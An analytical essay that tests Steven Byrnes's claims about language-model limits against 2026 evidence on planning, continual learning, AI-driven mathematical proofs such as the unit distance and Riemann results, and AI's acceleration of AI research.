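The narrow claim from 2022 and 2023, that language models cannot plan, is false. Language models can produce valid plans hundreds of steps long, and the best can do so even when the problem contains no familiar words. They can also work out the rules and goal of a small, unfamiliar environment and plan more efficiently than the median person who finishes. Anyone who still says that language models cannot plan must be making a different claim.

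One thing they might mean is that models cannot manage a long project reliably. This is still true of current models, as their failures at Epoch and in three-fifths of freelance projects show. The claim that this limit is permanent looks weak, because success at tasks lasting several hours has been rising quickly wherever anyone has measured it. Nobody has comparable measurements for projects lasting months or years, such as founding a company, which is Byrnes's test.

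They might also mean that models are poor at deciding what is worth doing. The evidence on this is thinner but more favourable to the sceptics. A planning problem states its goal, an ARC-AGI game has a set goal that the player must discover, and a freelance project comes with a brief. METR's evaluation-design task left models to decide more of what was worth doing, and they produced nothing METR's staff could use.

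These tests have not refuted the claim that matters most to Byrnes, largely because they barely address it. A model can plan very well with concepts it already has, or with rules it can learn in an afternoon, and still be unable to spend years building new concepts on top of one another. Astra's games end after a few hundred moves, and what it learns about them stays in its notes.

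## Experiments on learning after training

Developers want models to retain what they learn between sessions, because a model that improves with experience would be more valuable. In January 2026, *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, quoted Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that continual learning would get solved "in a satisfying way" that year.

Engineers can store what a model learns after training in its context window, in notes outside the model, in a small set of extra weights, or in the main weights. Only changes to weights could satisfy Byrnes, who argues that fixed weights can't support open-ended learning, but an employer might accept any of the four. Products mostly rely on text. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes continual learning in current agents as entirely explicit, with software keeping large collections of text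 files and inserting them into the context when they seem relevant. The inserted text is often irrelevant. For example, Claude, when using its memory system, has ended answers about unrelated subjects by mentioning the user's job search.

### Improvement over a sequence of tasks

Most benchmarks wipe a model's memory between problems, so they can't measure whether it learns from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests this with six sequences of related problems. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables and columns have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the table names and column formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes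 wrong.

The other sequences involve sales forecasts, disease studies, poker, a software project, and a radio band whose transmitters fall silent for long periods. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with a reset before every problem. They then calculated:

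normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

All rewards are averages over the sequence. If a system earns 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Subtracting the reward earned without memory matters because a strong model can do well on every problem without learning from the earlier ones.

The simplest method, keeping the whole history in the context window, did best. The table shows some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals. Mem0 is a program that extracts facts from past work and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons, which it updates after each problem.

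| Memory system | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notepad kept by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
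| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad kept by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for notepads and ACE, but Mem0 did as well as plain context with the same model. Claude Code's interval also overlaps the top system's, so the results don't show which of those two is better.

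The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The leading system learned quickly to forecast sales and map radio transmitters, but gained almost nothing at poker, the software project or the disease studies. On the database task, much of its gain came from avoiding the complete failures that were common without memory, rather than from steady improvement.

*Beyond Static Intelligence*, a conference talk by Asawa (2026), describes two typical failures. A model that had forecast sales too high lowered its forecast and learned that it was now too low. Instead of trying something in between, as a person would have, it forgot the earlier lesson and went back to its first, high forecast. In the disease studies, a model with a notepad failed to learn some definitions that applied to the study it was working on because it dismissed them as belonging to a different one.

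These results come from models released by spring 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 suggests that later ones may do much better. Astra scored lower there with notes alone, which is consistent with the poor results for notepads here. A gain score of 25.4% means the system captured about a quarter of the improvement possible in principle. A human expert might not capture all of it either, so the gain figures do not show how these systems compare with people.

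Even a perfect score would not satisfy Byrnes, because learning which prices are in cents requires no new concepts, and these sequences contain only tens of problems.

### New symbols in the context window

Byrnes's argument about the linear algebra textbook depends on unfamiliar terms being defined by other unfamiliar terms. Two laboratory experiments tested simpler versions of this problem and got opposite results.

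In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a kind of arithmetic in which each symbol stands for an element of an algebraic group (a set with a rule for combining its members) but can stand for a different element in the next sequence. The only clues are the worked combinations in the sequence, so the transformers have to infer each symbol's meaning from its relations to the others. They did so with near-perfect accuracy.

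A transformer with fixed weights can therefore work out the meaning of terms that are defined only by one another. But Todd and colleagues had trained theirs on many sequences of this type, so although the symbols were new each time, the idea of combining elements by a rule was already in the weights. Byrnes's hypothetical model would have to learn that idea as well.

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested general language models that had no such preparation. It generated tiny artificial languages from randomly chosen grammar rules, so that nothing in the training data could help, and had the models predict the next token. The models consistently did worse than n-gram models, which only count what followed the same few tokens earlier. They still did worse when they wrote out their reasoning.

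Losing to a counting program at such a simple task suggests that language models then relied more on familiar material than their fluency implied. However, the result dates from January 2025, and the later success at ARC-AGI-3, whose rules are also unfamiliar, makes it unsafe to assume that current models would still lose.

### Storing more than words

A model's notes leave out whatever it doesn't put into words, so some researchers save its internal activations instead. One method, called Cartridges, compresses a long document into a fixed number of key and value vectors, the kind a transformer normally computes as it reads. The model first generates practice conversations about the document. An optimiser then adjusts the vectors until the model's predictions with them match its predictions with the full text. Software can later load the vectors in place of the document.

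According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, models can sometimes combine compressed memories from several collections of documents, which building up knowledge this way would require. But each memory is optimised to match what the model does with the full text in its context window. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in context, a faithful compression of it won't help.

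Add-on weights go a step further. The usual kind is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Suppose W is one of the model's weight matrices, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Engineers leave W alone and learn two thin matrices, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows, so that the model uses:

new W = W + BA

The original matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many, so an adapter takes few resources to train and store. Removing it restores the original model.

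Training an adapter still takes time for each new document. Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana released in February 2026, avoids this delay by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce adapters. The hypernetwork reads a new document and outputs A and B directly, so the language model can use the document's contents without having them in the context window.

One commenter offered this as evidence against Byrnes, saying that hypernetworks can predict fairly accurately where the first few thousand steps of ordinary training would lead. That would be a shortcut, but Byrnes's argument depends on there being no practical shortcut through millions of steps. A method that works for thousands may not extend that far, especially if later steps depend on concepts formed in earlier ones. The hypernetwork's own weights are also fixed, so it might fail on a document full of concepts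 absent from its training, just as Byrnes's imaginary model fails on the textbook.

Byrnes called these "cool ideas" but said they did not qualify as the learning he meant. Another commenter asked whether much larger adapters, perhaps with as many weights as the model itself, would qualify if the system kept updating them. Byrnes's definition does not seem to rule this out, since such a system would change its weights permanently and have room for a lot of knowledge. Someone would still have to show that the knowledge kept growing.

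### Changing the main weights

The classic obstacle to updating a trained network is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys the ability to do an old one. It happens because the network stores its knowledge of both tasks in the same weights, and training adjusts them only for the new one. *Transformer* says forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the toy networks of 35 years ago.

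Developers train language models in several very different stages, and the models keep most of their earlier abilities throughout. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this procedure would not work if forgetting were still catastrophic. Wider networks forget less, partly because the adjustments for different tasks overlap less, and pretrained networks forget less than those that start from random weights. Some apparent forgetting is also shallow, since the earlier layers often still hold information about the old task and retraining the output layers recovers the skill fairly easily.

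Forgetting remains a problem, since training a model on everything that happens in use can damage old skills as easily as it adds new ones. It is also often unclear what the model should learn from a given session. User conversations haven't been carefully selected, as the data for a normal training stage is.

Context distillation is one way to make a model retain what it learns from experience. Developers give one copy of the model a document, a set of notes or a record of past work, and have it answer questions. They then train another copy, which cannot see the material, to give similar answers. With enough questions, this stores what the first copy got from its context in the second copy's weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this as an effective way to store skills, but says developers probably could not do it for every context a model encounters.

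Other methods differ mainly in how the training material is chosen and which weights change. In SEAL, a method from MIT, the model produces material for its own fine-tuning. End-to-end test-time training first prepares a model to benefit from further updates, then fine-tunes it on the text it is reading. Sparse memory fine-tuning changes only the memory slots that new data activates most, which limits damage to what the model learned earlier. Google's nested learning divides the weights into blocks that update at different speeds, somewhat like short-term and long-term memory in people.

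Asawa and colleagues point out that researchers usually test methods for learning after training on how well they predict text, insert particular facts or perform a new task when given training examples. None of these tests measures whether a system discovers something about its surroundings and later works better because of it. Their own benchmark does, but its first results cover only memory held in text. Methods that change weights, as Byrnes requires, have therefore not yet been tested on the benchmark best suited to showing whether they are useful.

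At least one company already updates the weights of a model in use. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning on data from real coding sessions and has released updates as often as every five hours, while most new models come months apart. All users get the same update, so the process is more like improving a product with customer feedback than like an employee learning one company's code.

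*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), published in November by researchers at several American universities, describes an experiment without a training procedure, in which an open model with 27 billion parameters edited itself. The model had access to its weights and graded answers, and could run itself. It looked for the cause of its mistakes and changed the weights it judged responsible. After the edit, its accuracy on problems it had never seen was 6.6 percentage points higher.

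The model could also repair a damaged copy that solved almost nothing. It restored the copy to more than 80% of the original accuracy on unseen image tasks, without access to the original weights. In one family of models, only the largest improved and repaired itself, while smaller ones made no edit or broke themselves. This ability may therefore improve with model size.

These results count against the idea that a language model can alter its weights only through a training program that humans have designed. They are weaker evidence on whether it can add knowledge, because the model may have removed a fault that was hiding an ability it already had. The 6.6-point gain also came from a single edit. A hundred edits in a row, with the later ones depending on what the model had learned from the earlier ones, would be much stronger evidence. None of these methods has yet shown that, so they fall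 short of the satisfying solution that Douglas predicted for 2026.

### Models trained on the past

Nobody has run Byrnes's linear-algebra experiment. The nearest attempts use models that know only old texts, since everything discovered later is new to them.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Talkie could not have learned about digital computers from this text. Levine and colleagues gave talkie and smaller models of its kind a few example Python programs, then had them write new ones for a standard test, with 100 attempts at each problem. They compared the results with those of models of the same design trained on the modern web.

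The old-text models did far worse, though their results improved slowly but steadily with size. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a slight change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. It wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model with 100 attempts could also find a one-character change without much understanding.

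Byrnes would expect roughly this result, since the models could adapt what they were given but not build on it. Anyone would also expect it of a small model trained on poor data. Levine and colleagues found that training on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie did worse than its modern twin on general benchmarks, even after they removed questions about things unknown in 1930.

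The experiment also falls short of the one Byrnes proposed in other ways. Talkie received a few short programs, while Byrnes proposed giving the model whole textbooks. Talkie could also draw on old ideas about arithmetic, logic and codes, whereas Byrnes would remove everything that depends on the missing subject. Linear algebra, the subject Byrnes suggested, would not work as the test for Talkie, because mathematicians had developed much of it long before 1931.

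A better experiment would take a far more capable model trained on old text and teach it a later subject in two ways. One copy would have the textbooks in its context window and could write unlimited notes, while another would have its weights updated by training on the same textbooks. If both copies did badly, the model was probably too weak. Byrnes's theory would gain support if only the retrained copy could solve problems that the books did not cover. Some researchers already expect, from intuition rather than experimental results, that talkie would learn modern science much more easily from training than from a very long context.

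Keeping later knowledge out is difficult even when the cut-off is a date. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts for anachronisms, yet talkie could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old documents can have wrong dates, and new editions add introductions and footnotes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checked for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cut-off reveal leaked text. The paper also measured how improbable descriptions of the events were under the model, and this improbability began to rise around the cut-off date. These checks are useful for facts, but a leaked concept would be harder to catch, because a passage can convey the idea of a matrix without using the word or mentioning a date.

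Telling a modern model to pretend that it lives in the past is no substitute for using a historical model. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a survey of work with historical models, says that the instruction does not reliably suppress later knowledge, particularly when that knowledge is only indirectly relevant to the question. For example, a model could avoid mentioning matrices and still be guided by what it had learned about them.

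### Does any of this meet Byrnes's definition?

Composer's regular updates, SEAL, and the model that edited itself all meet Byrnes's requirement of permanent changes to the weights. Giving a model a notepad does not meet it, however much the notepad helps, because the weights stay the same.

But he also requires open-ended growth like AlphaZero's, and none of the experiments here demonstrates that in a language model. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reaches a similar judgement with a different argument. It describes interference between old and new tasks as largely manageable and cumulative learning as the weakest area. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they still don't learn an entirely new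 field as efficiently as that experience should allow.

The definition is a poor guide to an agent's practical value. A coding agent with a year of well-organised notes might do everything an employer wants and still not meet the definition. Another agent could meet the first part by changing its weights every night, yet learn nothing useful. Byrnes's stricter standard is reasonable for his forecast, which concerns the invention of whole new sciences, but an agent that fails it may still be able to learn a job.

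He also expects that somebody will eventually invent real continual learning, and that it will look like an ordinary learning program that updates weights. If developers put such a program around a language model and it worked, his argument about imitation would still hold, because the learning would come from the program. But his further claim, that a closed system of language models cannot train useful new concepts into itself, would be wrong.

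### The case for routine engineering

Many people at AI companies think they can get most of the benefit of learning after training without a new principle. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out their reasoning. Language models need vastly more training data than people do to learn, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care more about how quickly the model learns within a session, which has been improving with reinforcement learning. New employees often need six months to become productive. If a context window could hold six months of experience on the job, the model might never need to change its weights.

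Context length may not be the main difficulty. By one estimate, ten million tokens would hold about a year of speech from someone who talks a great deal, such as a teacher. But in the tests by Asawa and colleagues, models forgot or misapplied lessons after only tens of problems. A longer window would hold more information but would not teach models how to use it.

Supporters of the engineering view reply that developers could extend the reinforcement learning they already use. Developers would have the model do one task, write notes, and do a second task with only those notes to help, then reward it for how well it did on both. Over many such pairs, the model should learn to write notes that are useful later. This would require no new theory, and a customer's private data could stay in the notes, outside the weights.

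*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* objects that reinforcement learning works well only when a task is checkable and also "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt it in identical conditions. A software repository is easy to duplicate, but the owner of a live shopping website will block the bots, and building a realistic copy of the site takes a lot of labour. The article gives this as one reason models have improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding. Six months of work in a particular office would be even harder to duplicate.

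Asawa suspects that researchers keep adding memory to finished models because they have already spent so much on them, and that a system designed from the start to learn in use might look quite different. He favours changing the weights and developing the architecture, data and learning algorithm together. This would be a larger change than improving the memory added to a finished model, though the system need not resemble the brain.

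*What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves two possibilities open. One is that a system could write notes, retrieve them when relevant and periodically distil the best into its weights. The obstacle to combining these steps is often the cost of frequent updates, especially separate ones for each user, but that cost should fall as smaller models become more capable. The other possibility is that the sharp division between context and weights is itself the problem. In animals, synapses change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, and several kinds of memory work together throughout.

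The same essay also questions how much the answer matters. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model could still produce new insights in it, and recent models appear to have done so.

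## Discoveries and AI research done by language models

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of Byrnes's claim that language models struggle more the further a task is from anything people have written down. The answers are unpublished, although the methods needed to reach them may be in print. Open problems also test the forecast in *A Bear Case* that models would need human guidance on unfamiliar problems. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), mathematicians have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026. How much these results bear on Byrnes's claim depends on how much of each solution already existed.

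### A counterexample in one attempt

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. In a large grid, twelve points lie exactly 5 units from the centre point, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1. Larger grids and better-chosen distances give more pairs, but their number grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

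An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who contributed to the paper, calls the conjecture the first famous open problem that AI has solved with no human help beyond training the model and giving it the problem.

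The points of a grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These numbers form a system of degree 2, and other number systems have higher degrees. Erdős stayed in one system and got more repeated distances by using more prime numbers. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of systems of increasing degree. Each system contains many numbers of size 1, and adding one of them to a point gives another point one unit away. In a simplified version of the proof, n points have at least n^(1 + ε) pairs one unit apart, where ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This contradicts Erdős's conjecture, which ruled out any fixed exponent above 1.

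Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Mathematicians knew how to build the endless sequences and had used them in coding theory, and two number theorists had published a similar counting argument. The model's new step was to let the degree grow without limit in this problem. Will Sawin, another contributor, explains that people might have missed this step because any single number system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there was no sign that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and thought of letting the degree increase, but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

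People checked the proof and simplified it. Sawin noticed that one prime was enough where the model had used many. But they disagreed about how original the proof was. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have ingenious ideas of their own and carry them through. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's, and notes that it adds no powerful new tools to geometry. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found it in about the time they spent studying the model's solution, if they had set out to look for a counterexample. It is doubtful that they would have, since most experts believed the conjecture, whereas the model spent most of its reasoning trying to disprove it.

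Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" is nominally a one-bit hint, though Gowers would count it as more because it contradicts what most experts believed. He guesses that this proof needs a fairly short series of hints, and that the human proof of a related Erdős conjecture on distinct distances needs a much longer one.

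This measures distance from the training data better than most methods do, because it separates what an expert could look up from what someone has to think of. Gowers estimates, in what he calls wild speculation, that the model did not go very far from that data. It still went further than *A Bear Case* allows, since nobody supplied the hints.

### Two models and one algorithm

In the 3-SAT problem, a computer must decide whether some combination of true-or-false settings satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition can be satisfied by any of three settings. With n settings, there are 2ⁿ combinations. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that better algorithms can reduce the exponent to a fraction of n but can't reduce that fraction to zero. Hundreds of papers rely on this proposal, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to show that other problems are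 hard.

Models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis on the same day, 16 October 2026, with nearly identical proofs, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that Claude found the core algorithm with no human input. Three experts spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable before the company released it.

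*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains where the saving comes from. The algorithm works in levels, and each extra level squares the size of the network it can handle while cutting part of the exponent by a constant factor. Repeated squaring reaches enormous sizes in a few levels, so the cuts accumulate very slowly as the problem grows. The running time is

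2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

where O allows for a constant multiple. The fraction multiplying n does shrink to zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks so slowly that the algorithm has no practical use. The paper estimates that algorithms of this type can't beat existing methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ settings, a number with some 1,800 digits.

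Much of the theory built on the old hypothesis may survive with small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can often rely on a weaker assumption instead. This assumption rules out exponents such as n^0.99, and the new algorithms do not contradict it.

Experts have said less about where the ideas came from than about what the result means. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to find the proof and explain how they thought of it. The coincidence in October is some evidence that the proof could be found with existing techniques, because two models are unlikely to invent the same radically new concept on the same day. But this is far from conclusive, since human mathematicians also make simultaneous discoveries, some of them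 very original.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as they can be.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that can stay unsolved despite great effort. He was answering people who thought somebody would already have found a more powerful kind of AI if one existed. He wrote that a $1 million prize had not produced a proof and that billions of dollars of spending might not have done so either, yet the proof might look elegant once somebody found it. He wasn't forecasting what language models could do, so the 2026 proof doesn't refute any prediction of his. His general point still holds, since the problem stayed open for 167 years.

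Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November, after working on it for about six weeks with an internal version of Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running it through several independent checkers.

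The argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler, related problem. To show that certain equations have few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated M times, there can be at most d/M solutions. Mathematicians use derivatives to produce repeated zeros, and whole numbers have no derivatives, so for decades nobody could extend the argument to ordinary primes.

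thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a note in which Alpöge says he guided the work towards a setting where two quite different ideas could be combined. This led him and Claude to consider a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link in the chain would stand in for a repeated zero. Claude then proposed using √X links for a sum over numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge credits Claude with tens of comparable steps.

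The Anthropic mathematician guided Claude by choosing the approach, but he could not have supplied the later steps himself. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

It is still unclear whether the proof contains new concepts. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. A chain of theta lifts that stands in for repeated zeros sounds more like a connection, if Alpöge's description is right. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from earlier work. His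 colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell whether it was a theory-building breakthrough or used existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was.

MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes a six-page note that Olga Holtz of Berkeley wrote with help from ChatGPT. Holtz defines a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). A zero off the critical line would make the sum exceed a certain bound, so if the sum always stays below that bound, the Riemann hypothesis is true. This half of the argument uses only mathematics known before Alpöge's announcement. The other half, which shows that the sum does stay below the bound, uses the theta lifts, and Holtz relies on the Lean code for it. If the proof contains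 a new concept, it is probably in this half.

### Recombination and its limits

Other results of 2026 look more like extensions of earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents, working under mathematicians' direction, showed in September that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the agents' approach. In August, Claude had raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said the result drew on decades of research, and it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis.

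Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, explained successes like these to Scientific American by saying that experts spend less time on a problem once it gets a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed. Daniel Litt, who checked the unit distance proof, says the best autonomous results have come from giving models whole lists of problems and seeing which ones they solve. Models may therefore be solving the problems that happen to be close to existing knowledge and leaving those that need a new theory unsolved.

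This explains the early successes well but fits the Riemann hypothesis badly. Number theorists had not neglected it, and many of them expected a proof to need new theory. Sceptics could reply that the solution must have been closer to existing knowledge than anyone realised, but they could say this of any problem after a model solves it. Gowers's hints would help here, because experts could estimate how long a series of hints a problem needed before they knew whether a model had solved it.

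Byrnes's sealed-datacentre argument concerns long series of discoveries that build on one another, so one great discovery would not refute it. The events of October and November come a little closer to such a series. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros stay some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Keating recognised many of the ideas in the proof, which people had toyed with but never put together. Alpöge's timeline of his own work starts on the same day, with OpenAI's announcement of what he calls a Stepanov determinant. He and Claude thus seem to have built on something that another company's model had found six weeks earlier.

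This work involved only two steps, far short of a century of science, and a human expert decided how to get from the first to the second. But the new material was only weeks old, so Claude is unlikely to have seen it used many times in pretraining. If Claude learned it mainly from its context window, Byrnes should find this harder to explain than the unit distance result. Anthropic has not said whether it trained the internal model further during those six weeks.

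### Do models need a proof checker?

In 2026, a commenter cited a new theorem-proving system as a sign that language models might build on their own discoveries. Byrnes objected that the system relied on the proof checker Lean to identify valid proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such tools existed.

A model with a reliable checker can make a million bad guesses and lose only time, as long as one guess is good. A person inventing a new field has no such checker and must judge for herself whether her half-formed ideas make sense. If models can make discoveries only where software can check their work, we can infer little from their record in mathematics about what they could do in philosophy, business, or parts of science where experiments are slow.

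A checker can guide a model's training or its search for a proof, but it doesn't help the model find a proof if it is used only after the proof is finished. Several of this year's results seem to have been checked only at that stage. OpenAI's model wrote its unit distance proof as ordinary mathematics, and people confirmed it by reading. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later translation into 14,831 lines of Lean, which takes two older theorems as given. OpenAI says its model found the 3-SAT proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Lean version confirms a slightly weaker bound than the written paper, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

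In August, Alpöge used Claude to write a nearly 100-page paper on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere and left human experts to check it. One of them complained in Quanta Magazine that it was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", though early signs suggested it was right.

So a model does not need a checker while it works to find a major result, though it may still need one in training. OpenAI could have rewarded the unit distance model for thousands of automatically checked proofs before anyone gave it Erdős's problem. Human students also learn from marked exercises, but the first mathematicians had no teachers to mark their work. Byrnes may well be right about the narrower objection that models need a checker in training, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how the companies trained their models.

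The Riemann proof also supports his view more than the others do. No one has read all 17 million lines, and Alpöge points to the Lean code to settle doubts about his explanation. Without a checker, mathematicians would have had little reason to believe the proof. Discussing the unit distance proof, Wood says that the published successes don't show how often models wrongly claim to have a proof. People filtered out those failures, but a model working alone in a field with no checker would have to do that itself.

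### More than an ordinary tool?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes accepted that language models would probably help researchers find the next AI paradigm, but only in the way that PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, already does. He later explained that such tools are useful but do not massively multiply the quantity or quality of the thinking that goes into a problem. He also wrote that he was not sure he would care if he was wrong, because his safety research concerns what happens after the new paradigm arrives.

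No language model has produced a recognised new paradigm, so the evidence is about how much language models speed up the development of better language models, which is easier than inventing a paradigm.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. It got these figures by having its own models rate the work. This method is weak because the ratings depend on what counts as leading, and a model may overrate contributions like its own. But the figure rose at least 26-fold in six months under the same method, which is hard to attribute to bias unless the bias also grew. The estimate also describes Claude as leading work, which people wouldn't say of a software tool such as PyTorch.

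The outside evaluator METR has since studied the effect on the pace of progress. It had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined training records, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of benchmarks after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

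METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If it means 80% of the increase in speed from 1 to 1.9, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast.

Staff estimated a much higher benefit in informal Slack polls, with some saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered without much thought and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run.

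There are also reasons to doubt the main estimate. The index may exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public must rely heavily on METR's judgement. Still, the result surprised people who had expected less. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

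A factor of 1.6 does not by itself show that a model is more than a tool, since a good programming language might save researchers as much time. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI advances their research mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions. But unlike PyTorch, Claude does some of the work that researchers used to do, and its share has been growing within a single year. Byrnes's comparison was reasonable in June 2025 but is a poor description of AI development in late 2026. His narrower claim, that models will not contribute much to inventing a new paradigm, depends on whether they can produce good ideas as well as do research work quickly.

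### Choosing what to try

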